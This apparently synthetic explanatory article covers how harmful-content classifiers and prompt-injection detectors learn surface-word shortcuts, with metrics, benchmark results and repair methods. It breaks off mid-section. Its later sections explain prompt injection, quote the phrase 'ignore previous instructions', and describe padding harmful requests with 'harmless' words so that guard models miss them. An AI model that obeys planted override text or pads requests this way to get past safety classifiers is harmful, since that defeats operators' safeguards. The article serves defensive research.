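# How harmful-content classifiers come to rely on single surface cues, and how to stop it

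## What these classifiers do and how a surface cue becomes a shortcut

Harmful-content classifiers label the text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block the harmful text. Companies run them alongside the large language models in chatbots and other products. The classifiers learn from labelled examples, which contain accidental patterns. If most of the harmful texts in a training set share a particular word, a classifier can score well by looking for that word and ignoring what the text means. It will then miss harmful requests that don't contain the word and block harmless ones that do.

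### From text to verdict

An input classifier checks the user's prompt before or while the main model works on it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives a reason for each. Blocking a bad prompt early avoids the work of answering it, while checking the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts. Some products have only one of the two classifiers.

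Many of these classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained only to label prompts or responses. Meta's Llama Guard is an early one and a common point of comparison. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a general language model with seven billion parameters on three quarters of a set of 13,997 English prompts and responses labelled by Meta's own testers. For each verdict, the model receives a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side of it or the AI system's. The first token of its answer (a token is the unit of text a language model produces in one step) should be "safe" or "unsafe". Language models compute a probability for every possible next token, and the score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token. If a text scores 0.83, the system blocks it when the operator has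 set the threshold at 0.5 but lets it pass at 0.9.

The best threshold depends on whether it is worse to flag harmless text (a false positive) or miss harmful text (a false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Precision also depends on how common harmful items are. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 2% of harmless ones has a precision of 98% when half of all prompts are harmful. When only 1% are harmful, the same classifier has a precision of 31%.

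Area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier's scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, without relying on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful items flagged against the share of harmless items flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Inan and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on their own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot. That drop doesn't by itself show that the classifier relies on a shortcut, because ToxicChat has its own definition of harm and only about 7% of its test prompts are toxic, which lowers precision for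 any classifier.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The word "kill" occurs in 450 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. The rule "flag the prompt if it contains *kill*" flags 450 harmful prompts and passes 490 harmless ones, so it classifies 940 of the 1,000 correctly. On new data in which half of each class contains the word, the same rule classifies only 50% of prompts correctly.

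| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with "kill" | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Harmless prompts with "kill" | 10 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 50% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 50% |
| F1 | 93.8% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.50 |

In this example, the word "kill" is a surface cue, which is a feature of a text's form, such as a word, stock phrase, format, position or language, that does not itself make the text harmful. The rule is a shortcut because it uses the cue in place of the meaning. A real guard model combines many features, so its failures are rarely this simple.

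The developer could not have found this problem by testing on the original thousand prompts. A random fifth set aside for testing would have given about 94% again, because the word is just as unevenly distributed in that fifth. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the X-ray, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. It did badly on scans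 from new hospitals. Enlarging the dataset does not reliably help, since a bigger collection from the same sources has the same regularities. A better check is to test on a held-out dataset, meaning one that contributed no training examples, and preferably one collected in a different way.

### Taking the cue away, or taking the harm away

Cue ablation tests directly for a shortcut. The tester can remove the cue and keep the meaning, for example by rewording a request for help with a murder so that it no longer contains "kill", and the verdict should stay "harmful". The tester can also keep the cue and remove the harmful meaning, in which case the verdict should be "harmless". A classifier that judges only by whether "kill" appears gets both cases wrong. A paraphrase test is a looser form of cue removal in which the tester rewords the text freely, keeps its meaning, and checks whether the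 verdict changes.

Each form of test is of little use alone, because a classifier that flags everything will pass every test that removes the cue but keeps the harm, and one that flags nothing will pass every test that removes the harm.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle with 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words and 200 harmful ones that differ from them by small edits. For example, it contrasts "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. They wrote the prompts for chat models, but researchers now test guard models on them too. Because each prompt is a single English sentence, good results are little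 evidence of how a model handles longer or messier text, though bad results still show a definite weakness.

### When a cue is legitimate evidence

A word can correlate with a label without being a shortcut. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) treats the link between a word and a label as genuine if one would expect the word, other things equal, to help determine the label. In film reviews, "failure" meets this test, but a simple classifier gave more weight to "Seagal", an actor's surname that does not meet it.

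Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, made the distinction more exact with two probabilities. Both concern the true label, whatever a classifier may make of the text. For a word *w* and the label "harmful", they come to this:

- probability of necessity = P(harmless without *w* | *w* present, text harmful)
- probability of sufficiency = P(harmful with *w* | *w* absent, text harmless)

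To estimate necessity, one swaps *w* for another word that fits the sentence and counts how often the harm disappears. To estimate sufficiency, one puts *w* into harmless texts and counts how often harm appears. The language a request is written in scores near zero on both, because translating a request doesn't change its purpose, so a classifier should ignore it. Replacing "kill" with "thank" in "How do I kill a person?" removes the harm, so "kill" is necessary in that sentence. But it is far from sufficient, since killing a Python process is harmless. A good classifier therefore has to use the words around "kill" as well, and the shortcut is to use "kill" alone.

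Negation is a hard case because it can make a sentence either harmless or hateful. Saying that no member of a group deserves to die is harmless, but deleting the "no" makes it hateful. Saying that a group's lives do not matter is hateful, but deleting the "not" makes it harmless. A detector that ignores negation cannot classify all four sentences correctly, and neither can one that always treats it as a sign of hate or of its absence. *HateCheck* (Röttger et al., 2020) tested hate-speech detectors on negation. Perspective, a commercial detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 96.4% of the hateful negations but only 3.8% of the harmless ones. It probably reacted to hostile phrases beside the name of a group and gave the negation little weight.

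*Competency Problems* (2021) sets a stricter standard than Joshi and colleagues. It holds that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label, so even "amazing" in a favourable film review counts as a spurious correlation. This is a sensible rule for building a test set, since a classifier can't do well by relying on keywords if no single word correlates with the label. But the rule seems too strict for deciding what a working classifier may use. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, while removal worked for an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had planted in the data.

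Necessary cues also make cue ablation harder to interpret. To keep the cue and change the label, the tester has to change something else in the sentence, and the classifier may fail because of that change instead. Joshi and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models tend to answer yes if the two share most of their words. They tested the same model on pairs from two test sets, using only pairs that share their words but where the conclusion does not follow. The model was right on 93.6% of the pairs from one set and 56.2% from the other, which also required understanding passives and adverbs like "probably". So a failed ablation is good evidence that something is wrong, but the size of the failure is a poor guide to how strongly the classifier relies on the cue.

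### History: toxicity and hate-speech detectors

Researchers found this problem in detectors for online comments years before guard models existed. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a toxicity detector trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the detector had learned the association. To fix this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, almost all harmless, that contained the identity words over-represented in toxic comments. They measured the effect by summing the gaps between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9. It rose to 77.7 when they added the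 same number of random passages instead, so the improvement came from what the new passages contained. AUC on ordinary comments hardly reflected the improvement, at 0.960 before the fix and 0.959 after it.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a more diffuse cue, the dialect known as African American English. A classifier trained on one standard collection of tweets flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, 94.3% against 87.5%, which is possible only because annotators had labelled the great majority of them offensive. The labels were partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told new annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, 33.1% of answers said that an African American English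 tweet could offend someone, compared with 42.5% without that information. A test that treats the original labels as correct won't reveal a shortcut like this, because the shortcut often agrees with those labels.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used minimal edits to create training data. Paid crowd workers turned positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, changing only what was necessary and leaving incidental things such as the film's genre in place. A linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, got 80% of the original reviews right and 51% of the rewritten ones. After training on 1,700 originals together with their rewrites, it got 87% of the rewritten test reviews right, compared with 61% after training on 19,000 originals alone. BERT, a pretrained language model, had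 a smaller gap to close, with 87% on originals and 82% on rewrites. The gain from training on rewrites may not be as large for harmful content as for film reviews. *HateCheck* then used minimal edits to test hate speech classifiers, with 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later did the same in ten languages. Perspective and two BERT detectors misclassified most posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, and most harmless uses of slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. All three handled swearing well in both hateful and harmless posts, so they relied on some keywords but not others.

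### Guard models and their datasets

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) that guard models show the same fault. Much of the research on this fault uses a small set of public models and datasets.

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents the model along with WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 labelled examples. The training part, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, and the test part, WildGuardTest, has 1,725 pairs of prompt and response, each labelled by three people. Both parts contain direct requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or programs write to get an answer the AI system has learned to refuse. The same process generated WildGuardTest and the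 synthetic examples that make up most of the training data. If that process tends to produce certain wording with one label, the pattern will probably appear in both parts, so a high score on WildGuardTest does not rule out a shortcut. WildGuardTrain also includes harmless prompts modelled on the prompt types in XSTest, which makes XSTest a less independent check for WildGuard than for guard models trained without such prompts.

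Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) created NVIDIA's *Aegis2.0* dataset to give companies training data they could use commercially. They report that OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuardTrain, which made it unsuitable for that purpose. *Aegis2.0* has 34,248 samples under 12 main and 9 finer categories of harm. People labelled each conversation as a whole, and where they found it unsafe, three language models decided by majority vote whether the response itself was harmful. A guard model trained on this data matched WildGuard's average F1 on three other test sets, including WildGuardTest and XSTest, with well under half as many training examples.

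## Question words and command verbs in WildGuard

In WildGuard's training data, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful prompts are often commands. In two examples from Tasawong and colleagues, the question "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" is labeled harmless, while a command to write a blog post shaming a teenager is labeled harmful. Words like "How" and "Write" therefore help predict the label in this dataset. They should help much less in ordinary use, where people often phrase harmless requests as commands and can easily phrase a harmful one as a question.

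The pattern probably arose because language models wrote most of the prompts, with different instructions for each label. Rao and colleagues built a pipeline to generate realistic harmful requests in 13 categories. For the harmless prompts, they had GPT-4 imitate the prompt types in XSTest or write about sensitive but safe topics. XSTest's harmless prompts are mostly questions, so imitations of them would tend to be questions too. A language model that follows the same instruction thousands of times also tends to reuse a few sentence patterns, so each label could end up with its own patterns. Rao and colleagues then used the same procedure to turn prompts of both kinds into jailbreaks, which may have weakened the difference in that part of the data.

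### Which words go with which label

To find the words that go with each label, Tasawong and colleagues used a statistic called local mutual information (LMI). For a word *w* and a label *y*, it is

LMI(*w*, *y*) = p(*w*, *y*) · log( p(*y* | *w*) / p(*y*) )

p(*w*, *y*) is the share of all prompts that contain the word *w* and have the label *y*. The fraction divides the label's share among prompts with the word, p(*y* | *w*), by its share among all prompts, p(*y*). If the word makes no difference, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the LMI are both 0.

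In the invented data from the previous section, "kill" occurs in 450 of 500 harmful prompts and 10 of 500 harmless ones. So p(kill, harmful) is 0.45, p(harmful | kill) is 450/460, or 0.978, and p(harmful) is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the LMI of "kill" and "harmful" is 0.45 × log(0.978/0.5) = 0.302. For "kill" and "harmless" it is 0.01 × log(0.0217/0.5) = −0.031. Invented counts for two more words show how LMI differs between common and rare words.

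| Word | Harmful prompts with it | Harmless prompts with it | Share harmful | LMI with "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 450 | 10 | 97.8% | 0.302 |
| to | 480 | 400 | 54.5% | 0.042 |
| strangle | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.003 |

"Strangle" occurs only in harmful prompts, yet "to" scores twelve times as high because it is more common. The score favors common words partly by design, since a classifier gains little from a rule that applies to five prompts in a thousand. But this also puts uninformative words on the list. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) applied LMI to word pairs in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. "To be" ranked above "unable to" as a sign of a false claim, although only 50% of the training claims containing "to be" were false, compared with 88% of those containing "unable to". *AmbiFC* (2021) likewise found word pairs in another such dataset that scored high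 because they were frequent, even though they did not indicate the label.

For WildGuard, the five strongest signs of a harmless label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The words associated with the harmful label included "Write", "Generate" and "Create", as well as "the", "of" and "that". Others, such as "controversial" and "against", were related to the topic. LMI cannot separate words that are legitimate evidence from words that merely accompany a label. *UNMASK* (2026) shows the same problem with pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm in the LMI formula without the frequency factor. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the top ten words were all insults, which are legitimate evidence of toxicity. None referred to the eight identity groups that researchers usually check for bias on that dataset.

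### Adding words and counting changed verdicts

An association in the data doesn't prove that the trained model uses it. Tasawong and colleagues therefore took the 100 words with the highest LMI for each label, harmful and harmless, and tested how they affected WildGuard and NemoGuard, NVIDIA's guard model trained on *Aegis2.0*. They drew each model's two word lists from its own training data.

They first strung together between 1 and 100 words from the harmful list, such as "controversial target from against". The strings contained no request, so they counted every flag as a false positive. Both guard models generally flagged more strings as the number of words grew, which did not happen with random words from the model's vocabulary. So the words can trigger a "harmful" verdict without any harmful request. That verdict may not always be a mistake, because a long string of words about controversy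 and targets does suggest a topic, and a cautious classifier might reasonably react to it. Random vocabulary is also a rather weak control. Words that are as common as those on the harmful list, but not associated with either label, would have been better.

The other test left a harmful request intact and appended up to 100 words from the harmless list. Tasawong and colleagues used 683 harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark built to detect excessive refusal. WildGuard wrongly accepted up to 20 of them (2.9%) and NemoGuard up to 135 (19.8%). Based on their ordinary recall on OR-Bench, 99.2% and 94.2%, the two models would have missed about 5 and 40 of the prompts without the added words. That leaves roughly 15 additional misses for WildGuard and 95 for NemoGuard. Appending any words makes the harmful request a smaller part of the text, so Tasawong and colleagues also tested random words.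 They report those results only as curves on a chart, so it is hard to tell how many of the additional misses came from the harmless list in particular.

NemoGuard's larger failure is surprising given its training data. In WildGuard's harmful training prompts, an average of 34.4% of words were on its harmful list and 9.6% on its harmless list. For NemoGuard, the shares were 23.0% and 24.8%, so its harmful prompts contained about as many "harmless" words as "harmful" ones. If a model's reliance on keywords depended only on how unevenly they occur in its training data, WildGuard should have been easier to mislead. One possible explanation is that WildGuard is extremely confident in nearly all its verdicts, right or wrong. A score close to 1 can fall a long way without crossing the threshold of 0.5, so counting changed verdicts could miss a good deal of sensitivity to the added words.

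### Six benchmarks with different wording

If WildGuard relies on these words, it should make more mistakes on datasets where the words occur in a different pattern. Tasawong and colleagues compared WildGuard's results on six benchmarks with the average share of a prompt's words that came from each list. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the share from the harmless list, then the share from the harmful list.

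| Dataset | Words in harmless prompts | Words in harmful prompts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | 33.0% / 16.5% | 9.6% / 34.4% | – | – |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% / 27.6% | 10.6% / 34.7% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% / 29.8% | 18.4% / 28.3% | 99.2% | 39.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% / 26.3% | 7.4% / 24.7% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% / 23.8% | 8.5% / 30.5% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
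| XSTest | 29.4% / 13.2% | 36.2% / 13.5% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% / 31.2% | 2.5% / 34.3% | 99.0% | 68.8% |

In every benchmark except XSTest, even the harmless prompts contain more words from the harmful list than from the harmless list. WildGuard's precision is highest on XSTest and much lower on most of the others, and Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in wording. But precision also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so false positive rates are easier to compare. The figures in the table imply that WildGuard flagged only 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 harmless prompts, all commands, and WildGuard flagged 45 of them.

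Comparing WildGuard with NemoGuard helps to check whether the JailbreakBench prompts are just harder. NemoGuard's word lists show the reverse pattern: XSTest's harmless prompts contain more words from its harmful list than from its harmless list (29.9% against 15.8%), while JailbreakBench's contain more from its harmless list (25.2% against 5.0%). NemoGuard flagged about 38 of the 250 XSTest prompts and 26 of the 100 from JailbreakBench. So on each benchmark, the model whose harmless-list words outnumbered its harmful-list words flagged fewer harmless prompts than the other model, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. This is probably the best support for the keyword account in the benchmark results, but it is not conclusive, because WildGuard also trained on harmless prompts modelled on XSTest. The reversal also suggests that question words went with the harmful label in NemoGuard's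 training data. If so, the cue comes from how someone built the dataset and has little to do with harm.

The evidence on missed harm is weaker. XSTest's harmful prompts are worded like WildGuard's harmless training prompts, and 36.2% of their words are on the harmless list. Tasawong and colleagues describe these prompts as commands, but their word counts suggest that most are questions, as expected given that they differ from XSTest's harmless prompts only by small edits. A rule that passed anything phrased as a question would miss nearly all of them, but WildGuard caught 183 of 200. WildGuard had its lowest recall on WildGuardTest, even though the wording of the harmful prompts there almost exactly matches the training data. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this to the jailbreaks in the test set.

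WildGuard had the highest average F1, 79.6%, of the six guard models that Tasawong and colleagues tested, and it doesn't work as a keyword detector. It seems to treat commands as one sign of harm among several, which matters most for harmless requests that already sound a little alarming. One of their examples of a false positive is a prompt asking for a scene in which the Beast from *Beauty and the Beast* receives Belle in his castle.

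### Subtracting the score of the shuffled words

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct WildGuard's verdicts without retraining it, using a method called counterfactual inference. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Score the prompt as usual.
2. Shuffle its words and score the result. The idea is that shuffling destroys the meaning and keeps the keywords, so this score should measure the effect of the keywords alone.
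3. Subtract part of the shuffled score from the original one.

As a formula, this is

f_CFI(*X*) = f(*X*) − α · λ · f(do(*X*))

Here *X* is the prompt, do(*X*) is the shuffled version, and f gives the model's logits, its raw scores for the labels before it turns them into probabilities. The weight λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are on a given list, and α sets the overall strength of the correction. Tasawong and colleagues corrected for one list at a time by setting the other list's λ to zero.

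Suppose a harmless command gets a raw score of 2.5 for "harmful" and 2.0 for "harmless", so the model flags it. Suppose also that the same words in shuffled order score 2.0 for "harmful", λ is 0.3, and α is 1. If the correction applies only to the "harmful" score, it lowers that score to 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9, and the verdict changes to "harmless". Prompts close to the threshold are the most likely to change because a small correction is enough to move them across it.

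The results below are averages over the six benchmarks, and an α of 0 means no correction.

| α | Harmful list: recall | Harmful list: precision | Harmful list: F1 | Harmless list: recall | Harmless list: precision | Harmless list: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 93.0% | 70.4% | 80.1% | 94.1% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 80.8% | 94.6% | 67.0% | 78.4% |
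| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Correcting for the harmful list at full strength raised precision by 5.8 points and lowered recall by 7.3. Correcting for the harmless list raised recall by 1.4 points and lowered precision by 4.1. F1 never rose by more than 1.2 points. An operator can already trade recall for precision by raising the threshold, so the correction is only worthwhile if it loses less recall for the same gain in precision. Tasawong and colleagues don't compare the two. WildGuard's extreme confidence might make the threshold hard to adjust finely, which would favor the correction, but that also needs a direct comparison.

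They explain the trade-off by saying that the keywords had also been producing correct verdicts, which disappear along with the wrong ones. That is plausible, but the second step also has a problem, because shuffling the words of a text doesn't destroy its meaning. If someone shuffles a request for a threatening email to a colleague, the words "threatening", "email" and "colleague" remain, and most readers could guess what the request was about. The linear classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on edited film reviews ignored word order altogether and still did well. The score of a shuffled prompt therefore probably reflects both the shortcut and legitimate evidence of harm, and subtracting it removes some of both.

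The drop in recall fits either explanation. One way to distinguish between the explanations would be to have people label the shuffled prompts. If they could tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the shuffled score must contain evidence that the classifier should keep. Another way would be to shuffle and score only words like "What" and "Write", leaving out words that indicate a topic.

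An earlier version of the method blanks out words instead of shuffling them. *Preconditioned Visual Language Inference with Weak Supervision* (2023) describes having the model score one copy of the text with every word blanked out and another with only some blanked out. The fully blank copy contains no evidence of harm, so its score reflects only the model's general bias towards one label, not the effect of particular keywords. The partly blank copy can be used to measure that effect, but the remaining words may still carry meaning.

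Other kinds of repair have a similar difficulty. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, by Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, found that training penalties meant to discourage shortcuts sometimes also suppress the features that determine the label. *MASKER* (2020), an early attempt to reduce keyword reliance in text classifiers, notes that a shortcut can improve accuracy on data like the training set. Some loss of accuracy on such data therefore doesn't by itself prove that a repair has gone wrong.

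### Training a model to do without single words

*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Shortcut Guardrail, a newer repair that looks for suspect words in the model itself. It is designed for models already in use, whose operators may not have the training data or know which shortcuts to expect. Tasawong and colleagues, by contrast, needed WildGuard's public training data to make their word lists.

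The method starts with gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much a small change in each token would affect the model's output. Li and colleagues found that in a biased model, the most influential tokens tend to be the shortcuts. They then use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training pushes the model toward forming the same internal representation of a text with or without an individual token. If removing "Write" from a request doesn't change the representation, the verdict can't depend much on that word.

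Li and colleagues tested this on toxicity detection, sentiment classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on guard models for AI prompts. For toxicity, they used CivilComments and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handles worst. Each group combines a label with the mention of an identity, such as non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Liu, Chen and colleagues show why this measure matters in *Just Train Twice*, where a classifier with 92.6% average accuracy got only 69.2% of that group right.

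Shortcut Guardrail reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.8% on CivilComments. *UNMASK* reports about 72% for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer and needs to know which comments belong to which group. The two figures come from different experiments, so the three-point gap means little. Still, Shortcut Guardrail gets a similar result without group labels or training data.

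Li and colleagues also planted an artificial shortcut in the comments. Wizwand's *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*, a table of benchmark results, lists these figures:

| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.2% | 21.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.2% | 20.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 53.6% | 24.0% |
| NFL | 53.6% | 26.0% |
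| Shortcut Guardrail | 57.2% | 39.6% |

Shortcut Guardrail did best by a wide margin and nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training. But the repaired model misclassified about three in five comments in its worst group, so it still relied on the planted cue.

According to Li and colleagues, the method preserves performance on data like the training set, which would be a clear advantage over subtracting the shuffled score. But this may not carry over to harmful prompts. The most influential word in "How do I kill a person?" may well be "kill", and a model that represents the sentence the same way without it has lost the main evidence that the request is harmful. The method seems to assume that meaning is spread over many words while a shortcut depends on one or a few, which is reasonable for a long comment but doubtful for a short request.

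More generally, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that identifying shortcuts requires some information beyond the training data. Two explanations of what causes the label can fit the same data equally well but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. In the invented data, "kill" might be what makes the prompts harmful, or it might just be a word that the writers of the harmful prompts happened to like. The thousand prompts and their labels would be the same either way. Attribution shows which words the model uses, but someone still has to decide whether it should use them.

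Fixing one shortcut can also strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* calls this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, after earlier work, and *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) lists it as a key limitation of its own repair. A guard model that no longer relies on question words might rely more on prompt length or another pattern in the same synthetic data. A test that only adds or removes question words would then show an improvement even if the model was no better on new prompts. Tasawong and colleagues studied only verdicts on prompts, so their results don't cover cues in an AI system's answers, such as the refusal phrases in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026).

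Tasawong and colleagues conclude that developers should address shortcuts during training, using more varied data and methods that direct the model towards the user's intent. For WildGuard, more varied data would mean many more harmless commands and harmful questions. They did not try this, but developers have tried adding harmless examples that contain a suspicious word to the training data of prompt-injection detectors, which look for text that tries to override an AI system's instructions.

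## The word "ignore" in prompt-injection detectors

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them instead of its user's or operator's. An attacker can type them into a chat, or hide them in a web page, email or calendar entry that the system opens while working for someone else. Zhuowen Liu explains in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) that the cheapest defense to deploy is a small classifier that screens outside text and drops whatever looks like an injection. If the classifier misses an attack, the system may send money or forward a file for a stranger, but if it is too sensitive, it drops ordinary text and the user's task fails.

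An injection doesn't have to mention anything harmful, so its wording often helps a detector more than its topic does. The best-known injections tell the model to "ignore previous instructions", and *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that explicit phrases of this kind dominate the training data. The data also contains few harmless texts that resemble attacks, so a detector can do well in training by reacting to "ignore". But people also ask whether they can ignore a warning in their code. *InjecGuard* (Li, Liu and Xiao, 2024) tested ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, on that question. The detector put most of its attention weight on "ignore" and reported an injection.

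Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a linear classifier, whose word weights can be read directly, on 27,093 prompts. Apart from very common words such as "the", the words weighted most heavily toward injection included "disregard", "instructions", "guidelines", "system" and "hidden". Words about overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of 872 harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. One harmless request, for help writing a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions) that would resist hijacking, scored 0.850 for injection.

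### How NotInject was built

Li, Liu and Xiao created NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words that are typical of attacks. To find the words, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of harmless prompts. For each word *w* they calculated

Δr(*w*) = R_b(*w*) − R_m(*w*)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless text and R_m its rank in the attacks. A word in 3,000th place in the harmless text and 200th place in the attacks scores 2,800. "The" is near the top of both lists and scores about 0, so this measure avoids the function words that local mutual information put on WildGuard's list. It is less reliable for rare words, because a few extra occurrences can move them up by thousands of places.

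GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed words it classified as atypical of attacks, and people checked the rest, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini used them to write 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. A language model and then human reviewers checked that all 339 sentences were harmless.

The three groups also differ in topic. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the one-word sentences to 19 of the three-word ones, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. ProtectAI v2's accuracy dropped from 76.11% on the one-word sentences to 46.02% on the three-word ones, and some of that drop may come from the change in topic.

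### Results in 2024

A detector that flagged nothing would score 100% on NotInject, so Li, Liu and Xiao also tested detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. The attacks came from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera, and BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections.

| Model | NotInject accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% |
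| Deepset | 5.31% | 34.06% | 91.50% |
| Fmops | 5.60% | 34.63% | 93.50% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 86.73% | 90.78% | 79.10% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 95.18% | 28.28% |

Prompt Guard passed only 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences, but this is weak evidence that it relies on trigger words because it also flagged 93% of the harmless prompts from WildGuard's test data. The evidence is clearer for ProtectAI v2, whose accuracy was about 30 points lower on NotInject than on ordinary harmless prompts.

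Llama Guard 3 made one mistake on NotInject but missed nearly three quarters of the attacks. It was trained to recognize categories of harm, and many injections don't fall into any of them. GPT-4o had the best balance of the models in the table, but it took almost eight seconds per text, compared with about 15 milliseconds for ProtectAI v2.

### Removing the trigger words

Li, Yu and colleagues ran a cue ablation on the 113 three-word sentences. They deleted the trigger words and tested five detectors again.

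| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words account for more than half of ProtectAI v2's false positives and most of those from Prompt Guard 2, Meta's newer detector. They make almost no difference to Deepset, which flags nearly all of the sentences with or without them. So detectors can score badly on NotInject for different reasons. The effect of the words may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because deleting them can leave a broken sentence that looks suspicious for another reason.

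Li, Yu and colleagues also report that inserting one trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. The closest figure in their results is a 49.4-point gap for Lakera Guard, but that compares sentences containing three trigger words with a separate set of ordinary prompts. Deleting the trigger words from the same sentences reduced Lakera Guard's false-refusal rate by only about 11 points, which is a better estimate of the words' effect.

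Attack data can also teach a model to react to where text appears in the prompt. SecAlign trains the main language model itself to resist injections, instead of adding a detector. Li, Yu and colleagues gave a Mistral model two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. After SecAlign training, it failed to give a usable answer to the first question in 1.1% of cases and to the second in 89.6%, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% for the original model. Attacks tend to come late in the prompt in the training data, so the model had probably learned to treat whatever comes second as an attack.

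### Testing every token on its own

Li, Liu and Xiao tried to remove the reliance on trigger words with additional training data. Their method works as follows:

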